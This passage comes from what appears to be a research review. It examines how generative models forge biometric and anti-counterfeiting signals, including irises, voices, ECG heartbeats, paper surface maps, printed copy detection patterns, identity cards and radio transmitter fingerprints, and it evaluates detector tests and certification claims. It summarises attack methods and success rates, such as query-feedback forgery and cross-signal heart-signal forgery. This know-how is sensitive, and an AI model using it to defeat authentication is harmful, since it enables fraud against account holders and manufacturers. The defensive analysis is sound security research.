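The columns have to be read together, since a judge can catch more fakes by flagging more of everything. A detector that flagged 42.3% of images at random would miss 57.7% of the fakes, so the Darmstadt entry did worse than guessing on the GAN images. Fraunhofer's was only somewhat better than guessing on the medium and high quality ones. Tinsley and colleagues compare people's miss rate of about 50% with chance, but people also did somewhat better than guessing, since they flagged 49% of the best fakes and only 38% of genuine images.

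Detection depended almost entirely on whether the training set included StyleGAN images. The organisers trained four kinds of network, and without those images the networks missed between 87% and almost 100% of the generated irises. That training set did include 10,000 artificial irises from an older method, but these evidently did not help the networks detect GAN images. When StyleGAN images were added, three of the four kinds missed at most 1.8% at any quality level, and the fourth, a vision transformer, missed up to 11%. All of them flagged less than 0.5% of genuine images. Tinsley and colleagues call this setup unrealistic because a defender would rarely have samples from the attacker's own generator. The generators' own discriminators, the networks that learned to spot fakes during GAN training, were not usable as detectors either. Those from StyleGAN2-ADA flagged every image, including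 genuine ones.

The generated irises did not represent specific people and the organisers ran no matcher, so the miss rates do not measure impersonation. The detectors also received the images directly as files. Tinsley and colleagues expect such images to appear mainly in injection attacks, although the detectors were built for presentation attacks.

The University of Notre Dame (2025) prepared a set of morphed iris images for one task in the 2025 edition, and Biometric Update's *Dermalog dominates in iris biometrics liveness detection competition* (2025) describes them as products of deep-learning models. The German company Dermalog won every part of the competition against half a dozen university teams. Its software was 99.99% accurate at catching modern patterned contact lenses, which the organisers now regard as detectable. They still regard the morphs and the attacks in a task based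 on real payments as a challenge. Few companies entered, so it is hard to say how other commercial products would have done.

Diffusion models have entered iris research more slowly. The survey *Synthesizing Iris Images using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2024) names hybrids of diffusion models and GANs as a promising way to capture iris texture. Yadav and Ross presented such a hybrid for detecting iris attacks at a 2025 workshop, whose papers appear in CVF's *Foundation and Generative Models in Biometrics* (2025). The 2023 GAN images and the 2025 morphs cannot show how often a diffusion-made iris would match a chosen person, which is what an operator would most want to know.

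### Voices

Researchers have run large public tests on speech for years, which makes it a useful comparison with images. ASVspoof 5, held in 2024, had one track for detectors of fake speech and another for systems that must both recognise a speaker and reject fakes. It used recordings of about 2,000 people and about 32 ways of generating or converting speech, including diffusion-based generators such as Grad-TTS. Some of the attacks were also designed to mislead detectors.

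The organisers' two reference detectors had EERs of about 29% and 36%. The best entry that trained only on the official data reached about 8.6%, and the best that could use outside data and large pre-trained speech models reached about 2.6%. Broad training helped with speech as it did with irises, even though the test attacks differed from those in the official training data. An EER of 2.6% is still high for a telephone bank, because the detector would flag about one genuine caller in 38 as fake.

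These error rates cover all the attacks together, so they don't isolate diffusion-based speech. They are also detector EERs, which don't measure how often a speaker verifier would accept a diffusion-generated voice as the target's. That rate may depend on how much of the target's speech the generator has.

### Heart signals

Some wearable devices can record an electrocardiogram (ECG), which measures the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Many more record a photoplethysmogram (PPG), which tracks the pulse by shining light into the skin. Researchers have proposed using either signal to log users in, partly on the assumption that outsiders cannot easily obtain it.

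Krish, Paoletti and colleagues (2024) challenged that assumption in *Biosignal Authentication Considered Harmful Today*. Their attacker has one kind of heart signal from the target, perhaps from a leaked health record or a video of the face, in which slight colour changes reveal the pulse. A GAN called BioForge turns this signal into the kind the login system expects. The attacker can submit signals to the system but does not know how it works. The researchers tested the attack on rebuilt versions of published systems, using small public collections of 15 to 53 people.

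The researchers report that most systems accepted a forged ECG more than half the time within ten attempts. This result needs a baseline, because the systems were often poor at telling ordinary people apart. Each threshold was set at the equal error rate (EER), which ranged from 1% to 35% for ECG. The table shows how often a random stranger would be accepted at least once in ten independent attempts at some of these error rates.

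| ECG system | Collection | EER | Stranger, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDITH | WESAD (15 people) | 1.0% | 10% |
| EDITH | BIDMC (53 people) | 2.9% | 25% |
| Deep-ECG | BIDMC (53 people) | 8.0% | 57% |
| ECGXtractor | WESAD (15 people) | 14.6% | 79% |
| KeyToYourHeart | BIDMC (53 people) | 35.4% | 99% |

Any impostor's success rate over ten tries should exceed the one-try error rate, so that alone could explain why, as Krish and colleagues note, the success of forged signals over ten attempts often exceeds the EER. A 50% success rate in ten tries is striking for EDITH but unremarkable for KeyToYourHeart, which would let in nearly every stranger within ten tries. These estimates for strangers are somewhat too high because they treat one person's tries as independent.

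In several cases, the systems accepted forged signals nearly as often as the user's own. Krish and colleagues also found that two systems with similar equal error rates, Deep-ECG and ECGXtractor, differed greatly in how often they accepted forgeries, so ordinary accuracy did not predict resistance to forgery. The GAN followed its source so closely that when a pulse recording contained a spurious extra beat, the generated ECG did too. In the main experiment, however, the generator had trained on earlier recordings from the same collections, including recordings of the people it later imitated. The training did not link a person's pulse recordings to their ECGs, but an attacker might do worse against someone whose recordings the generator had not trained on.

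In *Cross Signal Attacks Against Cardiovascular Authentication Systems*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used diffusion models to generate ECG and PPG signals, then tried to impersonate users without knowing how the authentication systems worked. They also extracted pulse signals from video to attack ECG-based systems. Averaged over all the algorithms, 45% of attacks succeeded within five attempts.

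The abstract doesn't report the FMR or the number of people tested, and both affect what the 45% figure means. If the matcher's FMR were 1%, five random strangers would succeed about 5% of the time, so 45% would be a serious result. If the FMR were 11%, 45% would be no better than chance, because five independent tries with an 11% chance each would succeed about that often. The ECG systems that Krish and colleagues rebuilt have FMRs both above and below 11%. The study is good evidence that diffusion models can produce heart signals that authentication software accepts, but it doesn't establish that they do so better than the earlier GAN.

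An attacker may not need the target's signal at all. *A novel dictionary attack on ECG authentication system using adversarial optimization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same group, searched for ECG signals that match many users, as DeepMasterPrints did for fingerprints. It adjusted real signals instead of using a diffusion model. At an FMR of 1%, the attack succeeded against 20% of users on average, and against up to 62% with five attempts. The paper found that the templates of different users tend to form clusters, so a signal tuned to one cluster can match many people in it. It did not test the attack at NIST's limit of 1 in 10,000, a level at which master fingerprints lost most of their effectiveness.

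### Why the results differ

The features that a matcher compares are part of the reason. A face template describes the whole face in numbers that a diffusion model can take as a condition. Minutiae are separate points at exact positions, and ordinary denoising does not reward getting each one right. Hussein and colleagues therefore recommend adding ridge and minutiae constraints when training diffusion models. A heartbeat has a much simpler shape than a face or fingerprint, so it is easier to imitate, but it also gives a matcher less to distinguish people by.

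In *Evaluating a Bimodal User Verification Robustness Against Synthetic Data Attacks*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues combined face recognition with the motion a person makes when picking up a phone, using data for 86 users. They found that GAN-generated data seriously threatened the face check but not the gesture check. The difference may come from the traits themselves or from researchers being better at generating faces than movements.

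The amount of training data differs even more. The diffusion model behind the Idiap face reconstructions was trained on 42 million face images. The iris generators had about 400,000 images, Abbas and colleagues' fingerprint generators had about 21,000, and the heart-signal collections came from a few dozen people each. Small collections also hamper defenders, because fifteen people give only 105 different pairs. Even with many heartbeats per person, that is too few to show that a matcher keeps its FMR to 1 in 10,000, so a forger's success rate on such data has no reliable baseline at the thresholds that matter most.

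The remaining difference is whether a generated file can reach the sensor. A remote face check accepts pictures from the user's own phone, and a telephone line carries any sound, so a synthetic face or voice may need only a way into the data stream. Fingerprint readers, iris scanners and wrist sensors usually sit next to the matcher and measure a body, so a generated sample has to become a physical object or signal, or enter behind the sensor. Physical fakes also leave traces that detectors recognize well. In the 2023 iris competition, Fraunhofer's software missed under 1% of printed eyes and about half of the better GAN images.

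Krish and colleagues describe a 2017 attack in which physically presented heart signals fooled the Nymi band, a wristband then in payment trials with MasterCard. The attack used recordings similar to the user's own ECG and no generative model. A comparable test with diffusion-made signals, or with GenPrint's fingerprints on a working reader, would show how much of the laboratory success carries over to physical sensors.

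## Laboratory tests of document, product and radio-device authentication

Most experiments on packages, documents and transmitters test either a generated file or a physical sample, not both, as do most experiments on fingerprints and irises. Among the studies described here, only the one on identity cards used diffusion models to make the fakes. Two others used a diffusion model to detect copies.

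### How paper becomes a stored map

Researchers call the map of tiny slopes that a paper-surface system stores a norm map. Nakra and colleagues explain how an ordinary flatbed scanner can measure it. The scanner's lamp lights the page at an angle, so slopes that face the lamp look brighter than slopes that face away. On matt paper, the brightness of a point is proportional to n · v, where n is the direction the surface faces and v is the direction of the light. When the operator turns the page by 180 degrees and scans it again, the light reaches the paper from the opposite side. Subtracting one scan from the other gives

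(n_y v_y + n_z v_z) − (−n_y v_y + n_z v_z) = 2 n_y v_y.

The vertical part cancels, and the remainder is proportional to the tilt along one axis. Scans at 90 and 270 degrees give the tilt along the other axis. A phone can do the same with four or more photographs, but even a slight error in how the software aligns them spoils the map.

To check a carton, the system correlates the new map with the stored one. Unrelated sheets score close to 0 and identical maps score 1. Earlier studies estimated the chance of confusing two different sheets at between 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻¹³⁰. Nobody has compared enough sheets to measure such small probabilities directly, so these estimates must come from statistical models fitted to far fewer comparisons. They also apply to accidental matches, not deliberate forgeries.

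In 2024, Nakra and colleagues raised the possibility of forgery by diffusion model, but said the large amount of training data required could deter forgers. As defences, they proposed a hidden forensic check for the traces that generative models leave in their output and a lockout that limits how often anyone can query the system.

As with faces, a generator that has learned only what paper looks like in general can't match a particular carton. The forger also needs information about the target sheet, such as a stolen map of it or the authentication system's outputs.

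### Forged paper maps

Nakra, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Counterfeit Prevention Systems Utilizing Physically Unclonable Surface Features*, tested how much a forger can learn from the system's responses. They assumed that the forger controls the app that measures the paper, can send the server any map, and sees the similarity score the server returns. They made no physical copies because they consider the tangle of fibres impossible to reproduce, so the test covers only injection.

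The experiment used 18 sheets of résumé paper, each scanned three times. Fourteen sheets were the forger's own supply of the same type of paper, and the other four were the targets. Each map contained 40,000 numbers, and the system accepted any map whose correlation with the target was at least 0.3. A forger who did not use the fourteen sheets needed at least 11,742 queries. Within that many queries, four methods that used the sheets succeeded for 50%, 75%, 92% and 100% of targets. Their fastest runs took 5,957, 22, 330 and 416 iterations respectively, and an iteration may involve more than one query.

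None of these methods was a neural generator, and the researchers discuss diffusion models only as a future possibility. The sample is also very small. A rate of 92% fits 11 successes out of 12, which would be three scans of each of the four target sheets.

The experiment suggests that paper maps are less random than they look. The four methods described each map with only 31 numbers, which they derived from the other sheets. If the 40,000 numbers in a map were independent, the best possible correlation with this approach would be about √(31/40,000), or 0.03. The forgeries reached ten times that, so the maps of different sheets must share some structure. It may come from the type of paper, the scanner or the software that computes the slopes. Generative models learn this kind of shared structure, which makes the 2024 suggestion more plausible, though the experiment did not test it.

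The operator can't raise the required correlation much above 0.3. When the researchers photographed ten undamaged sheets with a phone, genuine maps correlated with the stored ones at only 0.46 along one axis and 0.36 along the other. Scratching a quarter of the patch with a key reduced the first figure to 0.16, ballpoint scribbles over 5% of the patch reduced it to 0.20, and crumpling reduced it to 0.03. A company that wants to accept scuffed cartons needs a lower threshold, which makes forgery easier.

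Nakra and colleagues argue that a factory scanner checks so many products that a hundred failed queries could go unnoticed, but that depends on how the operator counts failures. A server that counted them per product and returned only yes or no would help the forger far less. The forger must also have tampered with the app that does the checking, so a customer's unmodified app would still reject a counterfeit carton.

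A stolen map is more dangerous, and exploiting it requires no generative model. If the server accepts maps from the app, a thief could replay the stolen one directly. If the server accepts only photographs, the researchers consider it feasible to calculate suitable ones from the map, because the reflection formula is known. Unlike inverting a face template, this calculation may not need a trained network.

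### Copies of printed patterns

A copy detection pattern is a grid of random black and white cells that a manufacturer prints on a package. The manufacturer keeps the digital original, called the template. Printing spreads the ink a little, and a copyist who scans and reprints the pattern loses more detail. Many people assumed that nobody could copy a pattern with the smallest cells an industrial press can print well enough to pass as genuine.

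In *Machine learning attack on copy detection patterns*, Chaban, Taran and colleagues (2021) at the University of Geneva tested whether a neural network (not a diffusion model) could be used to forge these printed patterns. They printed 720 templates, each with 228 × 228 cells, on two industrial presses, the HP Indigo 5500 and 7600. The network estimated each template from a high-resolution scan of the print, and the researchers printed the estimates on the same presses. The forger therefore had the defender's equipment, as well as a set of templates with matching prints to train on. Few real counterfeiters would have these advantages, so the test is close to a worst case.

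When half the cells were black, the network got 6% to 8% of the 51,984 cells in a pattern wrong, or roughly 3,200 to 3,900 cells. When only 30% were black, it got 1.7% wrong, because a cell is easier to guess if most cells are white. The researchers used the half-black patterns for the rest of the study because they are the hardest to copy.

The researchers compared scans of originals and copies with the templates, using four standard measures of similarity. None could reliably separate originals from copies. A copy's additional errors are hard to detect because genuine prints also differ from their templates. When they simply converted scans of genuine prints to black and white, 18% to 20% of the cells were wrong.

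If all these errors were independent, the share of wrong cells on the 5500 would rise from about 20% for an original to about 25% for a copy, a difference that could hardly arise by chance over 52,000 cells. But print quality varied between originals, and the 5500 produced a group of originals that differed noticeably from the rest. The network probably also made most of its mistakes on cells that were already unclear in the genuine print, so many of the copy's errors would coincide with errors already in the original.

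Combining all four measures in a classifier helped, but the result depended on the press and on whether the classifier had trained on copies.

| Press | Classifier trained on | Originals rejected | Copies accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP Indigo 5500 | originals only | 10.9% | 26.4% |
| HP Indigo 7600 | originals only | 9.9% | 0.0% |
| HP Indigo 5500 | originals and copies | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| HP Indigo 7600 | originals and copies | 0.2% | 0.2% |

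Chaban and colleagues consider even the system in the last row inadequate for large-scale use. It would reject about 2,000 of every million genuine packages. They also note that a defender can't expect to have examples of every future kind of copy. A classifier trained on originals from one press rejected nearly all originals from the other, so a manufacturer with several presses would need a classifier for each.

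A diffusion model would have no obvious advantage in copying such patterns. It draws well because pictures have regularities, but the cells of a random, half-black pattern have none. Knowing all the other cells does not help to guess one that the ink has obscured, so all the information about that cell has to come from the scan.

### Better references for printed patterns

The template is a weak reference because it shows neither ink spread nor camera blur. In *Assessing the Viability of Synthetic Physical Copy Detection Patterns*, Chaban, Pulfer and Voloshynovskiy (2024) trained a GAN to predict how a printed template would look through a given camera, and compared the inspector's picture with that prediction. They tested 144 patterns from the same two presses with a scanner and six phone cameras, and reported the AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5.

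With correlation as the measure, the AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.97 with the template as the reference, depending on the press and camera, and from 0.93 to 1.00 with the GAN's prediction. An earlier photograph of the same physical print worked best as the reference, at 0.97 to 1.00, and the researchers attributed the one imperfect result to misaligned pictures. A photograph records how the ink fell on that particular package, which nobody can predict from the template, but the manufacturer has to photograph every package.

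In *Authentication of Copy Detection Patterns via Cross-Camera Dual-Synthetic Referencing* (Oleksiyuk, Chaban and Voloshynovskiy, 2026), the factory photographs each printed pattern once, instead of with every type of phone. A network then combines that photograph with the template to predict how the same print should look through the inspector's camera.

They justify this with the concept of mutual information, which also sets the limit on an impersonator's success in Maurer's theory. If X is the inspector's picture of a genuine pattern, T the template and E the factory photograph, then

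I(X; T, E) = I(X; T) + I(X; E | T).

The last term is the information the photograph gives about the inspector's picture beyond what the template gives. It can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the photograph captures some of the random ink spread.

The researchers tested this on patches of about 21 by 21 cells, less than 1% of a full pattern, with an older and a newer phone. The table gives the AUROC, with ranges covering three similarity measures.

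| Reference | iPhone XS | iPhone 15 Pro Max, macro lens |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 0.50–0.60 | 0.60–0.69 |
| Prediction from the template | 0.74–0.83 | 0.63–0.82 |
| Photograph from the other phone | 0.92–0.94 | about 0.95 |
| Prediction from template and the other phone's photograph | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Earlier photograph from the same phone | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |

On patches covering 9% of a pattern's area, authentication with the older phone was little better than guessing when it used the template alone. The combined prediction reached an AUROC of about 0.999 on patches of that size, so an inspector could check a package even if glare or damage hid most of the pattern.

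With this method, a printed pattern works much like a paper surface, because a copyist may recover the template but can't control where the ink spreads. The evidence comes from one press, the 5500, and from copies made with the 2021 method, which did not try to reproduce a particular package's ink spread.

### Diffusion models as authenticators

A team in Lyon has used diffusion models to check patterns. The method in Atoki, Tkachenko and colleagues (2026), *Diffusion-Based Authentication of Copy Detection Patterns*, relies on the fact that a diffusion model estimates noise better when it receives correct information about the image. The software adds noise to the stored template and asks the model to estimate that noise, giving it a scan of the printed pattern and a sentence that describes how the pattern was printed. It repeats this for six descriptions. Two name a genuine press, and four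 name a copy by the press that printed the original and the press that printed the copy. The system chooses the description with the smallest average error,

ĉ = argmin_c E ‖ε − f(x_t, t, z, c)‖²,

where ε is the noise, f is the model's estimate of it, x_t is the noisy template, t is the noise level, z is the scan and c is the description. It accepts the pattern only if ĉ names the press that the manufacturer used.

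The researchers tested the system on the Geneva patterns from 2021, with 144 examples of each of the six kinds. It rejected 4.2% of originals and accepted 0.5% of copies (three of 576). One table in the paper swaps these two averages, but the results for each press agree with the figures here. The 2024 GAN method, which the Lyon team retrained on the same data, rejected 11.8% of originals and accepted 6.4% of copies. Plain correlation with the template rejected more than a quarter of originals and accepted more than a quarter of copies.

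When the researchers excluded copies reprinted on a different press from the training data, the model still accepted none of them and rejected 2.4% of originals. However, these copies came from the same template-estimating network and the same two presses as the copies used in training, and only the combination of presses was new. The system depends on the wording of the descriptions, and it rejected 96% of originals when the researchers replaced the sentences with index numbers.

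In a second study, *Diffusion-Based Multi-Class Normality for OOD Detection* (Atoki, Tkachenko and colleagues, 2026), the team trained the model only on originals. At inspection, the software hides half of the template in a checkerboard arrangement, has the model reconstruct the hidden half using the scan, and then repeats this with the halves swapped. If the reconstruction errors are large, the system treats the pattern as a copy.

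This version accepted 1.0% of copies and rejected 10.1% of originals, for an average error rate of 5.5%. The best competing method, again the GAN approach from Geneva, averaged 10.6% under the same rules. The rejection rate is high partly because the team set the threshold at one standard deviation above the average error for originals. If the errors followed a bell curve, that rule would reject about 16% of originals. A looser threshold would reject fewer originals but accept more copies. The system rejected 18.0% of originals from the 5500 press and only 2.1% from the 7600.

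The diffusion method was only slightly better than the GAN method at ranking originals above copies, with an AUROC of 0.975 against 0.962 and overlapping margins of error. Its main advantage was that one threshold worked reasonably well for both presses. Both Lyon studies used the copies from 2021, so they don't show how a diffusion authenticator would handle copies made with a newer method. Both also used scans from a single high-quality scanner, while customers would use phones.

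### Nanoparticle tags

Some physically unclonable functions are tags that a manufacturer adds to a product. *Authentication through residual attention-based processing of tampered optical responses* (Wilson, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes one for computer chips, made of gold nanoparticles scattered at random on a surface. A microscope photographs the particles, and software stores their sizes and the distances between them, D_ij = ‖r_i − r_j‖, where r_i is the position of particle i. Turning or shifting the tag does not change these distances.

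Heat and wear also move a tag's particles a little, and the system must distinguish this from tampering, for instance when somebody tears a tag and fills the gap with new particles. Wilson and colleagues trained a neural network to make the distinction, and it was right 97.6% of the time. A simpler rule, which averages the distance from each particle to the nearest one in the stored pattern, was right 91.2% of the time. A rule that uses only the largest of those distances was right 54.9% of the time, because a single displaced particle can decide the result.

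All the tampering was simulated. The researchers generated artificial patterns, moved the particles, tore the patterns and refilled them. They trained the particle-finding software on real microscope images, but the network's 97.6% comes entirely from simulated damage of the kind it trained on. No test involved a forged tag or an image from a generative model. The result therefore describes how well the network recognises damage to a known tag and gives no false match rate for different tags. It also combines missed tampering and false alarms in one figure, although a chip buyer would care much more about one than the other.

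### Synthetic identity cards

Software that checks photographs of identity cards has to detect printed copies and cards shown on a screen. Developers struggle to train it because privacy rules make genuine card images scarce. In *ID-Card Synthetic Generation*, Zeng, Tapia and colleagues (2025) tried to make up for this shortage with synthetic images of Chilean cards that resemble genuine ones. In their hybrid methods, a diffusion model made only the portrait and ordinary software added the text and signature. In their one-step method, a diffusion model produced the whole card.

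They trained their own detector on the images, then tested it on 9,329 real photographs of genuine cards, prints, plastic copies and screens from several countries. The table shows the detector's equal error rate (EER).

| Genuine-class training images | Attack images in training | EER |
|---|---|---|
| 9,362 genuine cards | full set | 9.3% |
| The same plus 1,000 synthetic cards | full set | 8.3–14.4% |
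| 1,000 genuine cards | full set | 17.8% |
| 1,000 synthetic cards | full set | 33.7–47.5% |
| 1,000 genuine cards | reduced set | 11.4% |
| 1,000 synthetic cards | reduced set | 24.3–41.4% |

Each range covers four sets of synthetic cards. Only one set improved the detector when the researchers added it to the genuine images, and none came close to replacing genuine cards. These figures do not support Zeng and colleagues' conclusion that synthetic cards could potentially replace real ones with minimal error. The synthetic cards may have lacked features the detector needs to learn, such as traces of real cameras and wear. The comparison probably also put them at a disadvantage, because they were all Chilean while the test photographs came from several countries.

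The results for individual sets were also inconsistent. One of the hybrid sets gave the best result of the four when the researchers added it to genuine cards, but the worst when they used it in place of genuine cards in the test against the full set of attacks. The ranking of the methods means little because results differed so much between similar experiments.

These experiments measured how useful the synthetic cards were for training. To test whether a detector would accept them, the researchers submitted 1,000 cards from each of three methods to a commercial detector, along with 1,000 printed cards and 1,000 cards shown on screens. They counted the synthetic cards as genuine and the others as attacks. The EER was 3.81% for one hybrid method and 3.61% for the one-step method. The other hybrid method had a lower EER, which the researchers do not state. So at a threshold where the detector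 missed under 4% of the prints and screens, it passed about 96% of the synthetic cards as genuine.

The researchers wanted this result because they intended the images as training data. For banks it is a warning, and Zeng and colleagues remark that open platforms now make it easy to create images that deceive such detectors. The finding is consistent with the general weakness of PAD against injected files.

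The 96% figure is a limited measure of how often an attack would succeed. The researchers derived the threshold from the synthetic cards themselves, and a customer's product might use a stricter one. They included no genuine cards, so the result doesn't show how many real customers the same threshold would turn away. The test also covered only one component, and a bank could still read the chip or look up the card's number and find that the card belongs to nobody. The next section describes government tests of AI-generated identity documents on a wider range of products.

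### Radio transmitters

A receiver can try to recognise a transmitter by its signal. Every device distorts what it sends in a slightly different way, and researchers call this distortion a radio fingerprint. The path between the two antennas also changes the signal. Recognising transmitters this way could help a network reject an impostor before processing any of the message.

Shi, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Network for Wireless Signal Spoofing*, studied this in a simulation. The receiver used a neural network to decide whether a short signal of eight bits came from the expected transmitter. The device's fingerprint was a single number, a constant shift θ_T in the phase of its signal, meaning the position of the wave within its cycle. The path to the receiver added a random shift θ_TR, so a genuine signal arrived with the phase

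data + θ_T + θ_TR.

An attacker who records and replays the signal keeps θ_T but adds three further phase shifts, from the path to the attacker, the attacker's device and the path to the receiver. The paths also vary for genuine signals, so the receiver can't reject every unusual phase and accepts some replays.

Two cooperating attackers split the GAN between them. One transmitted generated signals, while the other, placed close to the target receiver, judged whether they resembled the genuine ones and reported back. The attackers did not know the genuine transmitter's phase shift or the properties of the radio path, but learned both indirectly through this feedback.

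| Signal | Accepted as the expected transmitter |
|---|---|
| Genuine | 92.7% |
| Random signal from another transmitter | 7.9% |
| Replayed recording | 36.2% |
| GAN | 76.2% |

The GAN succeeded almost ten times as often as a random signal and about twice as often as a replay. But the receiver was weak even against random signals. At its false match rate of 7.9%, at least one of five independent random attempts would succeed about 34% of the time. A network that collected longer signals before deciding could estimate the phase more accurately and might resist both kinds of attack better. The receiver's classifier had also never trained on GAN signals, and such training accounted for most of the difference in the iris competition.

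The simulated layout also favoured the attackers. The genuine transmitter was 10 units from the target receiver, while the attackers' receiver was only 0.1 units from the target. Shi and colleagues assume that receivers this close together get similar signals. In a real building, reflections from walls and furniture can change a signal noticeably within a few centimetres, so an accomplice might have to stand very close to the target. The eavesdropper in Ferrante and colleagues' model also needs correlated measurements.

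The experiment used no physical radios. A real transmitter distorts its signal in several ways, for example through its amplifier and its clock, but the simulation represents all of these distortions with one phase shift. An attacker's hardware would also distort every signal the generator produced, so the 76.2% can't be taken as the rate at which a GAN would deceive a receiver over the air.

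## Evidence from products in use: independent tests, fraud cases and surveys

Researchers who build their own test system, as Shi and colleagues did for radio signals, decide how strong it is. Commercial products have thresholds, attempt limits and extra checks that vendors rarely disclose. Evidence about these products comes from testing laboratories, government trials, police, regulators and the vendors.

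### What the standards measure

Laboratories that test for presentation attacks mostly follow ISO/IEC 30107-3, which defines APCER and BPCER. The standard specifies how to run and report a test but sets no pass mark, so laboratories and buyers choose their own.

The result depends on how much of the product the laboratory tests. The American laboratory iBeta describes three options in its *ISO 30107-3 Presentation Attack Detection Confirmation Letters*. A subsystem test covers PAD alone and gives the APCER and BPCER. A data capture test also includes quality checks, which may reject a blurred fake regardless of PAD. A full-system test adds the matcher and gives the share of impostor attacks that the system accepts. Only the full-system test resembles a login, and a certificate for PAD alone does not show whether the matcher would accept a generated face.

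The tests can be small. According to Biometric Update's *BixeLab testing activity highlights expansion of biometric assurance*, the Australian laboratory BixeLab tested a software kit called TrueID with 100 attacks using four types of fake and 40 genuine presentations by eight people. The fakes were sophisticated and probably cost a lot to make.

The main document on injection attacks is the European specification CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection*. Its 2024 edition covers attacks that replace or modify a biometric sample before the system extracts features from it. Laboratories distinguish the attack method, which is the route the fake data takes into the system, from the attack instrument, which is the fake itself, such as a generated video. A product can stop an attack by blocking the route or recognising the fake.

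The 2026 edition of *Biometric data injection attack detection* requires laboratories to check that the product still accepts legitimate users. It does not cover presentation attacks, fakes that fail because of poor quality, or cryptographic mechanisms such as secure elements, the chips that protect keys inside a phone. A product that relies on such a chip needs a separate evaluation of it.

An international successor, ISO/IEC 25456, is in preparation. Its editor, Kévin Carta, also edited the European document and directs CLR Labs, a company that offers this kind of evaluation (Carta, 2025, *Injection attack*). Few people know the subject well enough to write the standards, so some overlap between authors and testers is hard to avoid.

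The US programme that accredits testing laboratories does not yet cover injection testing under CEN/TS 18099. Biometric Update reports that BixeLab therefore described its evaluation of the Southeast Asian company Advance.AI as "in close alignment" with the specification.

Regulators are making these tests more important. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4) set rules for US federal agencies. Besides limiting false matches to 1 in 10,000, they require remote identity services that compare faces to use PAD, and they call for controls against injected media. Andrew Bud, chief executive of the verification company iProov, says in Biometric Update's *iProov becomes first vendor to achieve Ingenium Level 4* that NIST now requires injection attack detection. Requiring such controls is less strict than requiring a particular certificate.

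In the European Union, trust service providers, which provide legally recognised electronic signatures and similar services, must have their biometric systems tested by the end of 2026, according to *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS* (Singal, 2026). The rules, from the standards body ETSI, cover presentation attacks, injection attacks and the accuracy of the matcher.

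### What a perfect score is worth

*IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* (Burt, 2026) reports that injection attack detection from the French company IDEMIA Public Security blocked every attack in a BixeLab evaluation in October 2026. The company announced the result as independent validation of its WebCapture software against deepfakes and biometric fraud (IDEMIA Public Security, 2026). Vendors normally commission and pay for such evaluations.

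A perfect score means little without the number of attempts, since "all attacks" could describe thirty of them or three thousand. If each attack has a chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that n attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a perfect score at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or roughly 3/n.

| Attacks tried, all blocked | Largest plausible success rate |
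|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 600 | 0.5% |

BixeLab tested a product from Aware, an American vendor, with 600 injection attacks that used ten types of fake and four attack methods. None succeeded, according to ID Tech Wire (2026), and the product accepted every genuine user. With no successes in 600 attempts, the success rate for attacks of the tested kinds is probably below 0.5%. If the laboratory divided the attempts evenly, however, each type of fake accounted for only 60 of them, so the success rate for a single type could be nearly 5%.

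Even these figures are too favorable to the product, because they treat repeated attempts as independent. Software that blocks a fake once will usually block it again, so fifteen repeats of one attack may provide little more evidence than one. The formula also assumes that the tested attacks represent those that criminals will use, but a certificate cannot cover a type of fake that the laboratory did not have.

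A product can also get a perfect score without being tested on generated faces. iProov (2026) describes a 40-day evaluation by the laboratory Ingenium, which prepared at least three injection methods and fifteen attack instruments. The testers never got an injection method to work, so they never submitted the synthetic faces and deepfake videos. That is a good result for the customer, but it doesn't show whether the product can recognise a diffusion-generated face. The product wrongly flagged 1.3% of genuine users.

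Burt (2026), in *Advance.AI targets regional growth as SE Asia's local IAD provider*, counted eight providers that had passed an independent injection assessment by September 2026. This count does not give a pass rate, because a vendor that fails can fix its product and retest, and has little reason to publicise the failure. Certification is also partly a sales tool, and FIDO Alliance's *Battling Deepfakes with Certified Identity Verification* offers vendors independent testing as a "market differentiator". But a laboratory that passed everyone would soon lose its value to vendors, and accreditation bodies audit the procedures. The certificates are therefore good evidence that a product withstands the attacks covered by the test, but weak evidence that it withstands new ones.

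### The US government's tests

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) provides a better view of the market through its Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), held at the Maryland Test Facility. Vendors enter voluntarily, and DHS publishes their results, including poor ones, under code names. The 2025 round had separate tracks for matching, document validation and PAD. For each measure, DHS set a "threshold" for acceptable performance and a stricter "goal".

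The matching track compared selfies with the portraits on identity documents. It used 1,632 volunteers and three phone models, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten of the 16 products met all the thresholds and five met all the goals. Three products rejected more than half of genuine users.

The best product, from the American company Paravision, made 26 false matches in nearly eight million comparisons, mostly between unrelated people, or about one in 300,000. On the median product, false matches were 11 times as common between people of similar demographic background as between random strangers, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. A product with a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 for random strangers might have a rate of about 1 in 900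 for similar people. Shufti, another vendor that met the goals, reported 50 false matches in 250,000 comparisons between similar people, or 1 in 5,000, twice the rate that NIST allows.

These impostors were real people whose demographics resembled the target's, not spoofs as the article's headline suggests, and the track included no generated faces. The result is still relevant because a face reconstructed from a stolen template should resemble the target much more closely than a stranger of the same age and sex does.

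The document track tested seven products on driving licences or identity cards from Maryland and California. The fakes came through a collaboration with a forensic laboratory in DHS's investigations branch. Here, "false acceptance rate" means the share of fraudulent documents that a product accepted, not false matches between people. Only two products met the threshold for this rate, and one of those met the goal, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*.

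Some products accept ordinary forgeries so often that a fraudster has little need for a diffusion model. The product that rejected the fewest genuine documents, 0.6%, accepted 13.8% of the fakes. Another rejected over 97% of genuine documents and still accepted more than 10% of the fakes, so a forged card was over three times as likely to pass as a real one.

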